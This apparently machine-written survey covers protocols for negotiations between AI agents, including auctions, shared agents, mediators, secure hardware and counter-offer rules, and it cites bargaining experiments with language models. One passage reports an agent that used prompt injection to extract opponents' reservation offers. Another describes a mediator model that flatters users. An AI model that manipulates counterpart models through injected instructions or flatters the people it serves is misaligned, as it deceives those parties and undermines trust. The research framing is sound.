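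*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a protocol for markets that the designer doesn't know. A coin toss decides which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In equilibrium, this yields at least half of the best total that any protocol could achieve with private information. It also yields at least a quarter of the full surplus, a bound that later work raised to about 37%. No protocol based on honest reports can guarantee any fixed fraction of that best total without knowledge of the market.

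The coin toss works in an unknown market because it relies on the parties' knowledge rather than the designer's, so both agents must be able to use that knowledge. In the example sale, two skilled agents would average $6.25 each, the same as with a fixed price of $50. But if the seller's agent asks only its cost when it wins the toss, the seller gains nothing in that case and an average of $4.17 when the buyer wins. Overall, the seller averages $2.08 and the skilled buyer $12.50, a wider gap than under the midpoint rule, even though the toss is fair.

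### Whether models bid honestly

Albayaydh and Zhao tested language models in a second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is always best. Three copies of a model bid for an item worth, for instance, 40, 65 and 90 to them. They ran 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so in only one, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

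The item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions, so checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models. Most of the errors probably cost little. If the runner-up bids 65, the winner pays 65 whether it bids 75, 90 or 100, so an error would matter only in a closer contest.

The experiment shows that a model may fail to bid honestly even when no other bid would do better. It does not show how much a stronger agent would gain from such mistakes, because all the bidders in an auction were copies of the same model. Errors would cost more under the midpoint rule, since every dollar of error in a successful bid changes the price by 50 cents. At a fixed price, the agent only has to compare the price with what the item is worth to it.

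People often make the opposite mistake from the honest seller. In an experiment with sealed two-party sales, Possajennikov and Saran found that most participants bid strategically but failed to coordinate on the equilibrium that would have captured the full surplus. Each trader had only two possible values, chosen so that such an equilibrium could exist. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* also reports that people persistently shade their bids, although both sides would jointly gain from honesty. Some of these bids are never better than an available alternative.

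### Repeated blind bids and bonuses for honesty

Blind-bidding services such as Cybersettle use sealed offers to settle disputes over money, such as insurance claims. The claimant enters a demand and the insurer enters an offer, and the software shows them only whether the two figures meet. If they don't, the parties can usually try again.

Those further attempts bring back the advantage of holding out. Suppose the example sale allows three rounds, and an honest seller asks its cost each time. A skilled buyer can start low and raise its bid only after a failure. Its best plan is to make three evenly spaced bids, the last at six-sevenths of its value, so a buyer with a value of $70 would bid $20, $40 and $60. For a buyer with value v, the chance of a sale is 6v/700 and the average price is v/2. Across all buyer values, the buyer gains an average of $14.29 and the seller $2.04, compared with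 $11.11 and $3.70 in a single round. With many free rounds, the buyer could take almost all the gains from trade.

Some services also settle when the bid is slightly below the ask. If a gap of up to $10 is acceptable, a seller who honestly asks its cost of $60 could face a bid of $50 and have to sell at the $55 midpoint, losing $5. A seller's agent that understands the rule adds $5 to every ask, which restores the ordinary midpoint game, so the tolerance harms only agents that fail to adjust for it.

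A bonus procedure is meant to make honesty worthwhile. The midpoint rule sets the price, and whenever there is a sale, an outsider also pays each party half the difference between the bid and the ask. With a bid of $80 and an ask of $40, the price is $60 and each bonus is $20. After the bonus, the buyer pays $40, which is the seller's ask, and the seller receives $80, which is the buyer's bid. Neither party's own offer affects what it pays or receives, so honesty is best for both, and every worthwhile sale happens.

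The bonuses add up to the whole surplus, which averages $16.67 per negotiation, the minimum subsidy in Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. The platform could recover the money by charging each party $8.33 to enter, whether or not a sale follows. But a buyer with value v gains only v²/200 on average from the procedure, so a buyer who values the camera at less than about $41 would refuse to pay the fee. The parties would therefore have to agree to the fee before learning their own figures.

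The procedure is also vulnerable to collusion. If the buyer bids $100 and the seller asks $0, the outsider owes them $100, even if the camera is worth nothing to the buyer. Neither party gains by lying alone, but two capable agents that can talk beforehand may discover that they can profit by lying together.

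## One shared agent for both sides

Sealed bids still reward the side that is better at shading its offer, or judging how far to set it from its true value. If one system did the shading for both sides, a principal could no longer gain by bringing a better agent. A "shared agent" can mean several things. Each side may get its own copy of the same model and instruct it privately. A single agent may receive both sides' instructions and private figures and compute the deal. Or a mediator may act only for principals who delegate to it, while the others negotiate for themselves.

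### A copy of the same model for each side

Even when both sides use the same model, their instructions can differ. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, tested how much that difference matters. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it, and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal had $4,000 to divide. Participants' bonuses rose with the surplus their agents won, so they all had the same goal.

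The agents' results were still very unequal, varying at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale themselves, according to *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas under the same title, notes that 73% of the variation came from differences between the people who wrote the instructions. Measured traits such as personality and negotiating experience explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the instructions explained 63%. These shares overlap because the agents never saw the writers' traits, which could affect the result only through the text.

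Imas and his co-authors call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency", which differs from skill at bargaining in person. Bronevetsky reports that the gender gap in the human negotiations reversed when agents did the bargaining. A shared model may therefore change which party is weaker without making the parties equal.

The best available figure for the size of the effect comes second-hand, from eLLMo's summary of the study. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that variance was 16.5% higher between agents than between people, which makes the typical spread about 8% wider. It also reports that even splits made up 35% of outcomes between people and 14% between agents. eLLMo has an interest in this result because it sells simulated shoppers whose behaviour depends on their prompts.

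The competition with 182,812 negotiations supports the same conclusion, because all its agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier count of 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. Each agent bargained with every other agent over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Agents whose prompts emphasized warmth reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

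One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection (inserting instructions for the other side's model into an ordinary message) to get opponents to disclose the offers they were prepared to make. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate. If an opponent then proposed something worse than it had disclosed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Newer models than GPT-4o-mini may resist this trick better. Still, two copies of a model have the same weaknesses, and the principal who knows how to exploit them has an advantage.

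The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations did so by preparing before it made an offer. Its prompt told it to analyse both sides' priorities, set limits and compare strategies, and to hide this reasoning from the other side.

A platform that wants the copies to be equal therefore has to control the instructions as well as the model. It could ask each principal only for facts and priorities, and write the strategy itself. Project Deal came close to this. Claude interviewed every participant, and aggressive instructions made no significant difference. In the car experiment, participants wrote the whole strategy themselves, and better models made little difference.

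### One agent that computes the deal

In the example sale, all an agent needs from the two sides is the buyer's value and the seller's cost. If one agent receives both figures, there is no negotiation in which one side could outplay the other.

The obvious rule for such an agent, splitting the difference between the two reported figures, is the midpoint rule again, because a reported value works exactly like a bid. If the seller reports its cost honestly, a skilled buyer reports two-thirds of the camera's value and averages $11.11, while the seller averages $3.70. The rule only moves the contest from the negotiation to the writing of the brief, and a buyer can ask the strongest model available what to report.

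The agent can prevent this by shading for both sides. It treats each report as honest and converts it into the offer that a skilled bargainer with that figure would make under the midpoint rule. A buyer who reports a value of v gets a bid of 2v/3 + $8.33, and a seller who reports a cost of c gets an ask of 2c/3 + $25. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the camera sells for the average of the two:

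price = (v + c)/3 + $16.67

As in that equilibrium, the sale goes through only if the reported value exceeds the reported cost by at least $25.

Consider a buyer who values the camera at $80 and faces an honest seller. The buyer's average gain depends on what it reports:

| Reported value | Agent splits the difference | Agent shades for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| $53.33 | $21.33 | $11.57 |
| $70 | $19.25 | $14.63 |
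| $80 (honest) | $16.00 | $15.13 |
| $90 | $11.25 | $14.63 |

When the agent shades for both sides, the buyer does best by reporting $80. Reporting $70 instead would lower the price by $3.33 in the 45% of cases where the seller's cost is at most $45, saving the buyer $1.50 on average. But it would also lose the sales in the 10% of cases where the cost is between $45 and $55, which would have earned the buyer about $20 each, for an average loss of $2.00. The agent has already shaded the buyer's figure by the best amount, so any further shading costs the buyer more in lost sales than it saves on the price.

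The same reasoning applies to the seller. If both report honestly, each averages $7.03, as two skilled bargainers would. The seller who lost heavily under the midpoint rule now does as well as the buyer without knowing any strategy.

### The revelation principle

The contrast between these two rules illustrates the revelation principle, a basic result about designing rules for people with private information. For any equilibrium of any protocol, a neutral agent can collect each party's private information, play that party's equilibrium strategy on its behalf, and produce the same outcome. Honest reporting to the agent is then an equilibrium.

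To prove this, suppose a buyer with a value of $80 could gain by telling the agent $70. The agent would then play the strategy of a $70 buyer. But the buyer could have made the same gain by playing that strategy itself in the original protocol. Its original strategy would therefore not have been its best, so the parties would not have been in equilibrium.

The principle also limits what a shared agent can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite used it to prove the $14.06 limit on the total gain in the example sale. Every protocol has an equivalent in which a shared agent receives honest reports, so they only had to examine agents of that kind. A more intelligent shared agent can't exceed the limit, however well it understands the two parties.

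Honest reporting in this sense is weaker than strategy-proofness. It is a party's best strategy only if the other side is honest too, and if the agent and both parties share the same correct beliefs about the range of possible figures.

Suppose the agent assumes that costs run from $0 to $100, but the buyer knows that this kind of seller never has a cost above $50. A buyer with a value of $100 can report $75 and still get the camera every time, because $75 exceeds even the highest possible cost by the required $25. The buyer then pays $8.33 less in each sale because it knows the market better than the agent does. If a stronger model worked this out while preparing the brief, capability is an advantage again.

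Distrust causes a different problem. A seller that doesn't believe the agent will shade on its behalf may do so itself. If it reports the equilibrium ask instead of its cost, the agent shades that figure a second time. A cost of $40 becomes a report of $51.67 and then an ask of $59.44. More sales fail, and the honest buyer loses more than the seller does:

| Rule | Behaviour | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
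|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the reported difference | Skilled buyer, honest seller | $11.11 | $3.70 | $14.81 |
| Shade for both sides | Both honest | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |
| Shade for both sides | Honest buyer, seller shades too | $4.69 | $6.25 | $10.94 |
| Fixed price of $50 | Both honest | $6.25 | $6.25 | $12.50 |

The seller's distrust costs it 78 cents and the buyer $2.34. The shared agent therefore guarantees neither side a minimum payoff, and the platform has to explain the rule well enough for both principals to rely on it.

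The agent must also refuse some deals that, according to the reported figures, would help both sides. If the buyer reports $60 and the seller $45, any price in between would benefit both, but the agent must refuse the deal because the difference is below $25. If they could then submit new figures, each would start with an exaggerated one and improve it only after a refusal, as in repeated blind bidding. A helpful language model might not maintain such refusals, whereas a short program that applies the formula would, and it would also be immune to prompt injections in a brief.

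A shared agent gives each side only 78 cents more than a fixed price of $50 would, and the fixed price requires no confidential briefs. The case for a shared agent is stronger when a contract has several terms. Suppose next-day delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. An agent that knows both figures can add delivery to the deal and create another $10 of surplus. Poor contract terms caused most of the lost surplus in Liang and Xu's experiments, and an agent with both briefs could avoid many such terms. But the principals can misstate their figures for delivery just as they can for the camera, so the agent needs a rule that makes honesty worthwhile across the whole contract.

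### Mediators that act only for those who delegate

Some mediators only draft proposals or manage the stages of a negotiation, but a delegated mediator chooses actions for the parties that hand over their decisions. It sees who has delegated before it acts, so it can act differently depending on whether one side or both have done so.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such mediators in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players get 2 points each and two selfish players get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A mediator could announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate to it and act selfishly if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than playing selfishly, and it earns 2 points instead of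 1 if the other player also delegates.

Without any such mechanism, all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested acted selfishly throughout. They paired every model with every other to compare mediation with binding contracts, repeated play against the same partner, and reputation. Mediation and contracts produced the most cooperation. Cooperation from repeated play declined sharply when partners varied. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread, cooperation under the mechanisms rose further, which suggests that it did not depend on generous players.

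These results carry over to bargaining only in part. In all four games, every combination of moves that leaves all the players better off than selfish play also pays them equally, so the mediator never has to divide a surplus. But if a camera is worth $80 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, a price of either $45 or $75 would be better for both sides than no deal.

The players in these games also had no private figures. In the example sale, the midpoint rule would give two honest parties an average of $8.33 each and two skilled parties an average of $7.03 each, which looks like a social dilemma. A mediator can see whether both sides have delegated but not whether they have reported honestly, so it cannot simply enforce the better outcome.

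The mediator can still protect a principal who delegates alone. Suppose the honest seller delegates in a sealed-bid sale under the midpoint rule and the skilled buyer does not. The mediator submits the equilibrium ask for the seller, and the buyer's best reply is the equilibrium bid. Each side averages $7.03, as if both had delegated. The seller's gain nearly doubles from $3.70, and the buyer doesn't have to consent. In this case the mediator is in effect a more capable agent for the weaker side. It can work with a single formula because the sealed-bid protocol is simple. In an open negotiation, it would need bargaining skill.

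In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tried mediation in a simulated market. Eighteen agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or cheat by taking the goods and delivering nothing. As in *CoopEval*, the agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. A design specified whether the mediator would carry out a trade, split the difference between the quantities the two sides had proposed, or cancel, depending on who had delegated to it.

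Mediation ranked first among eight conditions, which included reputation scores, binding contracts, paid punishment and communication alone. Ng and Shen added as many as 16 scripted disruptive agents over the course of 200 rounds. They then replaced these with agents run by a language model and tested six successive versions of the attackers' prompt. The strongest attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued.

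The mediator prevented cheating on delivery, but it could still enforce unfair terms. One of its options, which Ng and Shen call "execute fair", carries out a trade on whatever terms the proposer offered. Suppose a proposer offers one unit for three. It spends 1 point to produce its unit and receives goods worth 9, a gain of 8. The other agent spends 3 points and receives goods worth 3, so it gains nothing. If they exchanged two units for two, each would gain 4. A stronger agent that could talk its partner into the first trade would keep the whole surplus, and the mediator would ensure that both sides delivered. Since every agent in the market ran on DeepSeek-V3, the experiment does not show how often this would happen between unequal agents.

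Letting the agents choose the mediator also favours the stronger ones, because an agent that writes a more persuasive proposal, or better understands what a design will do, can get a mediator that favours it. A platform could avoid this by setting the mediator's design before it admits any agents.

### Whether the agent favours one side

Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they may still favour buyers or sellers. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If those averages applied to the $4,000 surplus in the Camry deal, replacing an OpenAI model with an Alibaba one on both sides would move $1,200 from the seller to the buyer. A company that always sells and picks the shared model could choose one that favours sellers and truthfully tell its customers that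 both sides have the same agent.

A published formula is easier to check for neutrality than a language model. An auditor can submit a case and its mirror image, in which the buyer's new value is $100 minus the seller's old cost, and the seller's new cost is $100 minus the buyer's old value. A neutral agent should swap the two gains. For a value of $80 and a cost of $40, the shading rule sets a price of $56.67, so the buyer gains $23.33 and the seller $16.67. In the mirror image, the value is $60, the cost is $20 and the price is $43.33, so the buyer gains $16.67 and the seller $23.33. With a language model, the auditor would have to repeat this test many times and with differently worded briefs, because the answers vary.

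The agent's owner may have interests that conflict with those of both sides. If the owner earns a commission on each completed sale, it has a reason to approve deals that the rule should exclude. Principals who noticed this would start shading their reports again. A flat fee for each session, whether or not it ends in a sale, removes that particular incentive.

### What secure hardware can assure

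A shared agent knows both reservation prices, so a leak is worse than in an ordinary negotiation. The usual technical safeguard is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, designed such a system for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor may then use the idea without paying. In their design, both sides send agents into the sealed environment:

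1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
2. Inside, the inventor's agent discloses the idea, the investor's agent evaluates it, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

The inventor can then disclose the idea in full, because the investor receives it only by paying. In the model, the two agents evenly split whatever the deal adds to what the inventor could earn alone. If an idea is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 without it, the deal adds $60,000, so the inventor gets $70,000 and the investor keeps $30,000.

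Stephenson and colleagues take this even split from the Nash bargaining solution, which assumes equally skilled bargainers. If one agent were much stronger, the hardware would still keep the idea safe, but that agent would take most of the $60,000. The researchers also consider agents that make random mistakes, and find that a budget limit on one side and a right to refuse on the other preserve most of the gains, though each safeguard only sets a reservation floor, the worst deal its side can be left with.

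Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can fail, and propose dividing the secret among environments run by different providers, so that several would have to collude to recover it. Suppose three must collude, each breach has an independent 50% chance of detection, and each provider loses $1 million if anyone detects a breach. The chance that all three escape detection is one in eight. For a secret worth $21 million, each provider would get $7 million if they escaped, so its expected gain would be $875,000, equal to its expected penalty. Collusion is therefore unprofitable for a secret worth less than $21 million. With a single provider, that threshold would be $1 million.

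Attestation can also prove to both principals that the agreed program ran, but not that the program is fair or that the briefs are true. The investor's agent can test an invention inside the environment, but no test there will show what a camera is worth to its buyer, so the pricing rule has to give the buyer an incentive to report that value honestly.

The principals have to learn the result even if the environment is perfectly sealed. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a version of the design in which they receive only the final agreement, but under the shading rule the price alone reveals the other side's figure. A buyer who reported $80 and sees a price of $56.67 can calculate the seller's cost as 3 × ($56.67 − $16.67) − $80 = $40. At a fixed price of $50, the buyer would learn only that the cost was no higher than $50. Even with secure hardware, a seller that expects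 to trade with the same buyer again has a reason to overstate its cost in the first sale.

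## Structured phases and mandatory counter-proposals

A shared agent has to learn both sides' private figures. If the principals don't want that, each can keep its own agent while a platform limits what the agents may send at each stage. In a structured phase, for example, agents may only list priorities, only criticize a draft, or only answer yes or no. A simpler restriction is a mandatory counter-proposal, which prevents an offer from becoming final until the other side has made its own.

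### Working from a single draft

The best-known staged procedure comes from diplomacy. As Simmons recounts in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher devised a method in which a mediator writes one draft and the parties never exchange drafts of their own. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) describes how the drafting works. With a private interview added at the start, the procedure has five steps:

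1. Each agent privately tells the mediator what its principal cares about most.
2. The mediator writes a first draft, which binds nobody.
3. Each agent says what is wrong with the draft, but may not edit it or submit another.
4. The mediator revises the draft and asks for criticism again, until it sees no way to improve the text.
5. Each side accepts or rejects the final text as a whole.

In the earlier camera example, the camera costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer, and next-day delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer. The mediator's first draft sets a price of $60 with ordinary delivery. The buyer's agent objects that delivery is too slow, and the seller's agent objects to paying for anything faster. The second draft offers next-day delivery for a total of $70, and both accept. Each side gains $25, compared with $20 under the first draft.

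Neither agent named a price, so neither could gain from an extreme opening offer or learn from the other's concessions. Neither agent could accept anything before the last step, so one that tends to take the first price it can afford had no chance to do so.

President Jimmy Carter used this drafting method in September 1978 at Camp David, where he mediated between Egypt and Israel. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit mentions multiple annotated drafts of the two framework documents. According to *“Getting Control” at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, Carter chose the site partly because he expected to have better control over the flow of information there. The talks led to a peace treaty the following year, but the drafting method may not be the only reason, because the United States was also a superpower with its own interests in the region.

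Software may be able to handle the private interviews. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. The system's error in inferring the students' preferences was 36% smaller than the mediators'.

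The system was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who talked to it rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward than before, while those who talked to a person rated them as less important. A mediator that flatters both sides could therefore make them harder to reconcile. New instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8%. Bergen and Kraus measured only how well people were prepared, not whether the interviews led to better deals.

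Skill still matters when the agents criticize drafts. A mediator might start at $60 and move the price by $2 in favour of whoever complains. If both agents complain about the first two drafts, the price stays at $60. If the buyer's agent then stops complaining while the seller's agent objects to six more drafts, the price reaches $72, and the buyer's gain drops from $20 to $8. The seller's agent has won a better price without making an offer. A fixed number of drafts, with one criticism per side for each, would limit this, but it would not stop an agent from exaggerating its priorities in the private interview.

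The final vote works only if no new draft can follow it. If the mediator responds to a "no" with a better draft, the vote becomes another round of criticism, and the advantage returns to the agent more willing to refuse. A vote with no further drafts ensures that each side gets at least its reservation value, but it doesn't guarantee either side a share of the surplus.

### Typed messages and a checking layer

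A platform can enforce stages only if it can distinguish offers from other remarks. It can do this with typed messages, which require an agent to give each message a label, such as offer, acceptance or exit, and fill in fixed fields. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote such a format for Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google introduced for communication between agents. Every offer in their format includes its turn number, the proposed division and the deadline.

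A checking layer between the agents inspects each message before delivery. It returns any message that breaks a rule to the sender, such as an offer made out of turn or a change to the deadline. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the layer attaches a warning and forwards it. It also records everything, which helps in later disputes.

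Albayaydh and Zhao tested the system on a division of two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued a unit of the first good at 2 points and a unit of the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If each took all of its preferred good, they would earn 400 points together. Splitting both goods evenly would earn only 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two copies of the same model negotiated 30 times in each format:

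| Model | Format | Reached agreement | Average share of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | about 97% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
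| Llama 4 Scout | Typed and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The averages and standard deviations cover only the negotiations that ended in agreement.

Agreement improved by one negotiation out of 30 for the smaller model and two for the larger, which could easily be chance. In an earlier run, the smaller model's recorded agreement rate in free conversation was 70%, largely because the researchers' software failed to recognize agreements. Even in the corrected run, the software recorded three failures, two of which turned out to be deals. In the third, an agent had written "ACCEPT" after its own new proposal. With typed messages, an agent cannot make and accept an offer in the same message, and both sides know whether they have a deal.

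Checking made results more consistent for both models but barely changed the average outcome. For Llama 3.1 8B, much of the improvement in consistency only undid the extra variation that typed messages had introduced. Checking also can't detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message follows the format. Since both agents always ran on the same model, the trials don't show whether any of this narrows a capability gap.

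A badly written rule could even widen the gap between unequal agents. Under the published format, the shares that the two agents demand for themselves in their latest offers may not add up to more than 100% of either good. If a platform enforced this literally, an agent that opened by demanding 90% of each good would limit the other agent's next demand to 10%. A platform should therefore test its rules with an agent that tries to exploit them.

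### Offers without words

A stricter format removes free text altogether, as in the numbers-only trials by Liang and Xu. Weaker models suffered most:

| Models | Agreement, with messages | Agreement, numbers only | Surplus captured, with messages | Surplus captured, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
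| All nine models | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The average length rose slightly, from 2.98 to 3.15 rounds. Messages seem to help weaker agents coordinate on a good contract, so banning them outright has a drawback, even if it also prevents persuasion and lies.

The average split hardly changed. Buyers got 53.5% of the surplus with messages and 54.8% without. But there were large shifts in opposite directions for individual models. Between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, and between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39.8% to 64.1%. For Gemini-3-Flash, it fell from 51.4% to 45.9%. GPT-5.2's split did not change detectably.

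Banning messages could hurt a seller using GPT-5-mini more than one using GPT-5.2, because apparently only the weaker seller relies on its messages. The same ban might help a buyer using GPT-5-mini. Both predictions about unequal pairs extrapolate from negotiations between identical agents. A less drastic rule would put all prices in typed fields and allow text only for describing the goods and terms.

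### Dividing a shrinking $100

Mandatory counter-proposals affect the order of offers. To see why order matters, suppose two agents divide $100 by taking turns proposing a split, and each refusal shrinks the sum by 10%. Both know the rules, plan ahead perfectly, and accept any offer at least as good as what they would get by refusing.

If only one offer is possible, the proposer keeps everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. If the responder can make a second and final offer, it can refuse the first and take all of the remaining $90, so the first proposer has to offer $90 immediately and keeps $10. With a third offer, the advantage returns to the first proposer, who can refuse the second offer and take all of the $81 then left. The responder's second offer would therefore have to give up $81 of the $90 and keep $9, so an opening offer of $9 is enough.

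With no last offer, every proposer is in the same position apart from the size of the sum. Call the amount that a proposer gets out of $100 x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer with $90 to divide, and so can expect 0.9x. The first proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest:

x = 100 − 0.9x, so x = 100/1.9 = $52.63

The responder gets $47.37. Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this is the only outcome if neither side ever relies on a threat it would not carry out.

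| Maximum number of offers | First proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $90.00 |
| 3 | $91.00 | $9.00 |
| 10 | $34.28 | $65.72 |
| 11 | $69.15 | $30.85 |
| No limit | $52.63 | $47.37 |

The right to make the last offer is worth a lot, even after ten offers. To end talks without giving either side this right, a platform could end them at random, with a 10% chance after each refusal, so that nobody knows which offer will be the last. In expectation, this is the same as shrinking the sum under negotiation by 10% after each refusal.

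Language models do not seem to reason backwards from a deadline like this. In Liang and Xu's negotiations of up to ten rounds, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, averaged over all patience settings. The advantage of making the last offer may therefore be small between typical agents today, but a more capable agent could learn to exploit it.

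### What a forced counter-offer is worth

Adding a rule that nobody may accept an offer before making one makes the opening proposal irrelevant, since the responder can't accept it. The responder makes the first offer that counts, with $90 left, and keeps $47.37, exactly what it would have received without the rule. The first proposer gets $42.63, so it bears the entire $10 loss the rule causes. If each round takes a second and costs almost nothing, the rule wastes almost no money and has almost no effect on two perfect planners.

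The rule should matter more for an agent that accepts too readily. In the example sale, where cost and value can lie anywhere from $0 to $100, suppose a weak buyer's agent accepts the first price it can afford. A skilled seller then does best to ask for a price halfway between its cost and $100, as if it were making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Requiring a counter-offer changes the average gains, but not always in the buyer's favour:

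| Rule | Buyer's counter-offer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-offer required | None | $8.33 | $4.17 | $12.50 |
| Counter-offer is the last offer | Half its value | $4.17 | $8.33 | $12.50 |
| Counter-offer is the last offer | 10% below its value | $13.50 | $3.00 | $16.50 |
| Seller may reply with a final price | 10% below its value | $16.67 | $0.00 | $16.67 |

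In the last three rows, the seller opens at $100 whatever its cost, to avoid revealing anything. If the buyer's agent has a good formula and the last word, its gain doubles. If it simply offers 10% less than its value, it does worse than before. It buys the camera in 45% of cases instead of 25%, but its average gain per purchase falls from $16.67 to $6.67.

The result is worst if the seller can reply. Suppose a buyer who values the camera at $80 counters with $72. A seller that has seen weak agents counter this way before infers the $80 value and asks for that price, and the buyer accepts a deal that leaves it no gain. Without a counter-offer, the buyer's value would have stayed hidden. A platform that requires counter-offers should supply weak agents with a sensible one, or have both sides submit sealed opening offers so that neither can adjust its offer to the other's.

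### Whether agents take the first offer

The rule also assumes that accepting first offers is a common error. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence, from a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for customers looked for restaurants and building contractors, whose agents answered questions and sent proposals. Customers' agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, taking the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

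This bias affects how agents choose between sellers rather than how they haggle with one. It may also be less harmful than it looks. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a companion test of search results, and if the proposals were also identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. In a market with several sellers, requiring the agent to collect a few proposals before paying would address the problem more directly than requiring a counter-offer. The newest of these models date from 2025. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how agents choose between bookings, still requires a model to pass a check for this effect before interpreting its preferences, but that doesn't show how common the bias still is.

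In two-party bargaining, immediate acceptance is rarer. When both sides lost 10% for each round of delay, Liang and Xu found that middle-tier pairs agreed in the first round in 15.0% of negotiations, baseline pairs in 10.0% and flagship pairs in 0.6%. GPT-5-mini did so in 15.0% of negotiations, and GPT-5.2 never did. The counter-proposal rule would apply mostly to weaker agents, as intended, but would leave most of their negotiations unchanged.

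Liang and Xu achieved part of the same effect more simply by removing every mention of costly delay from the agents' instructions. First-round agreements fell from 8.5% to 4.3% across all models, talks lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and the agents captured about the same surplus as before. A principal can make this change to its own agent's instructions without anyone else's consent.

### Who gains from extra rounds

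Requiring a weak agent to keep negotiating exposes it to an opponent that is better at it. GPT-5.2 already held out longer than GPT-5-mini when selling, and earned more. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals. The model that took the largest share also closed the most deals. Bergemann and colleagues also cite Green and Plunkett (2022), whose agents, trained on eBay data, beat human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

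More rounds also mean more chances to make a mistake. An agent that errs in 2% of rounds gets through two rounds without an error 96% of the time, but through ten only 82% of the time. Liang and Xu suggest that this is why baseline models do best when they finish quickly, while flagships can take time to explore.

These findings favour requiring one counter-offer and then allowing only a few more rounds, rather than leaving the talks open. None of these experiments compares unequal agents with and without the rule, so we don't yet know how much of the surplus gap it would remove. The most useful trial would require GPT-5-mini to make a counter-offer when negotiating with GPT-5.2, test it in both roles, and vary the number of rounds that follow.

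### Empty counter-offers

Either side can also comply with the rule without really bargaining. A weak agent may answer an asking price of $72 with $71.99 and then accept $72. A strong agent may receive a serious counter-offer, ignore it and repeat its first price as final. In both cases the checking layer detects the required messages, but the result is the same as if the rule didn't exist.

American labour law has long dealt with a similar problem. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but it does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession.

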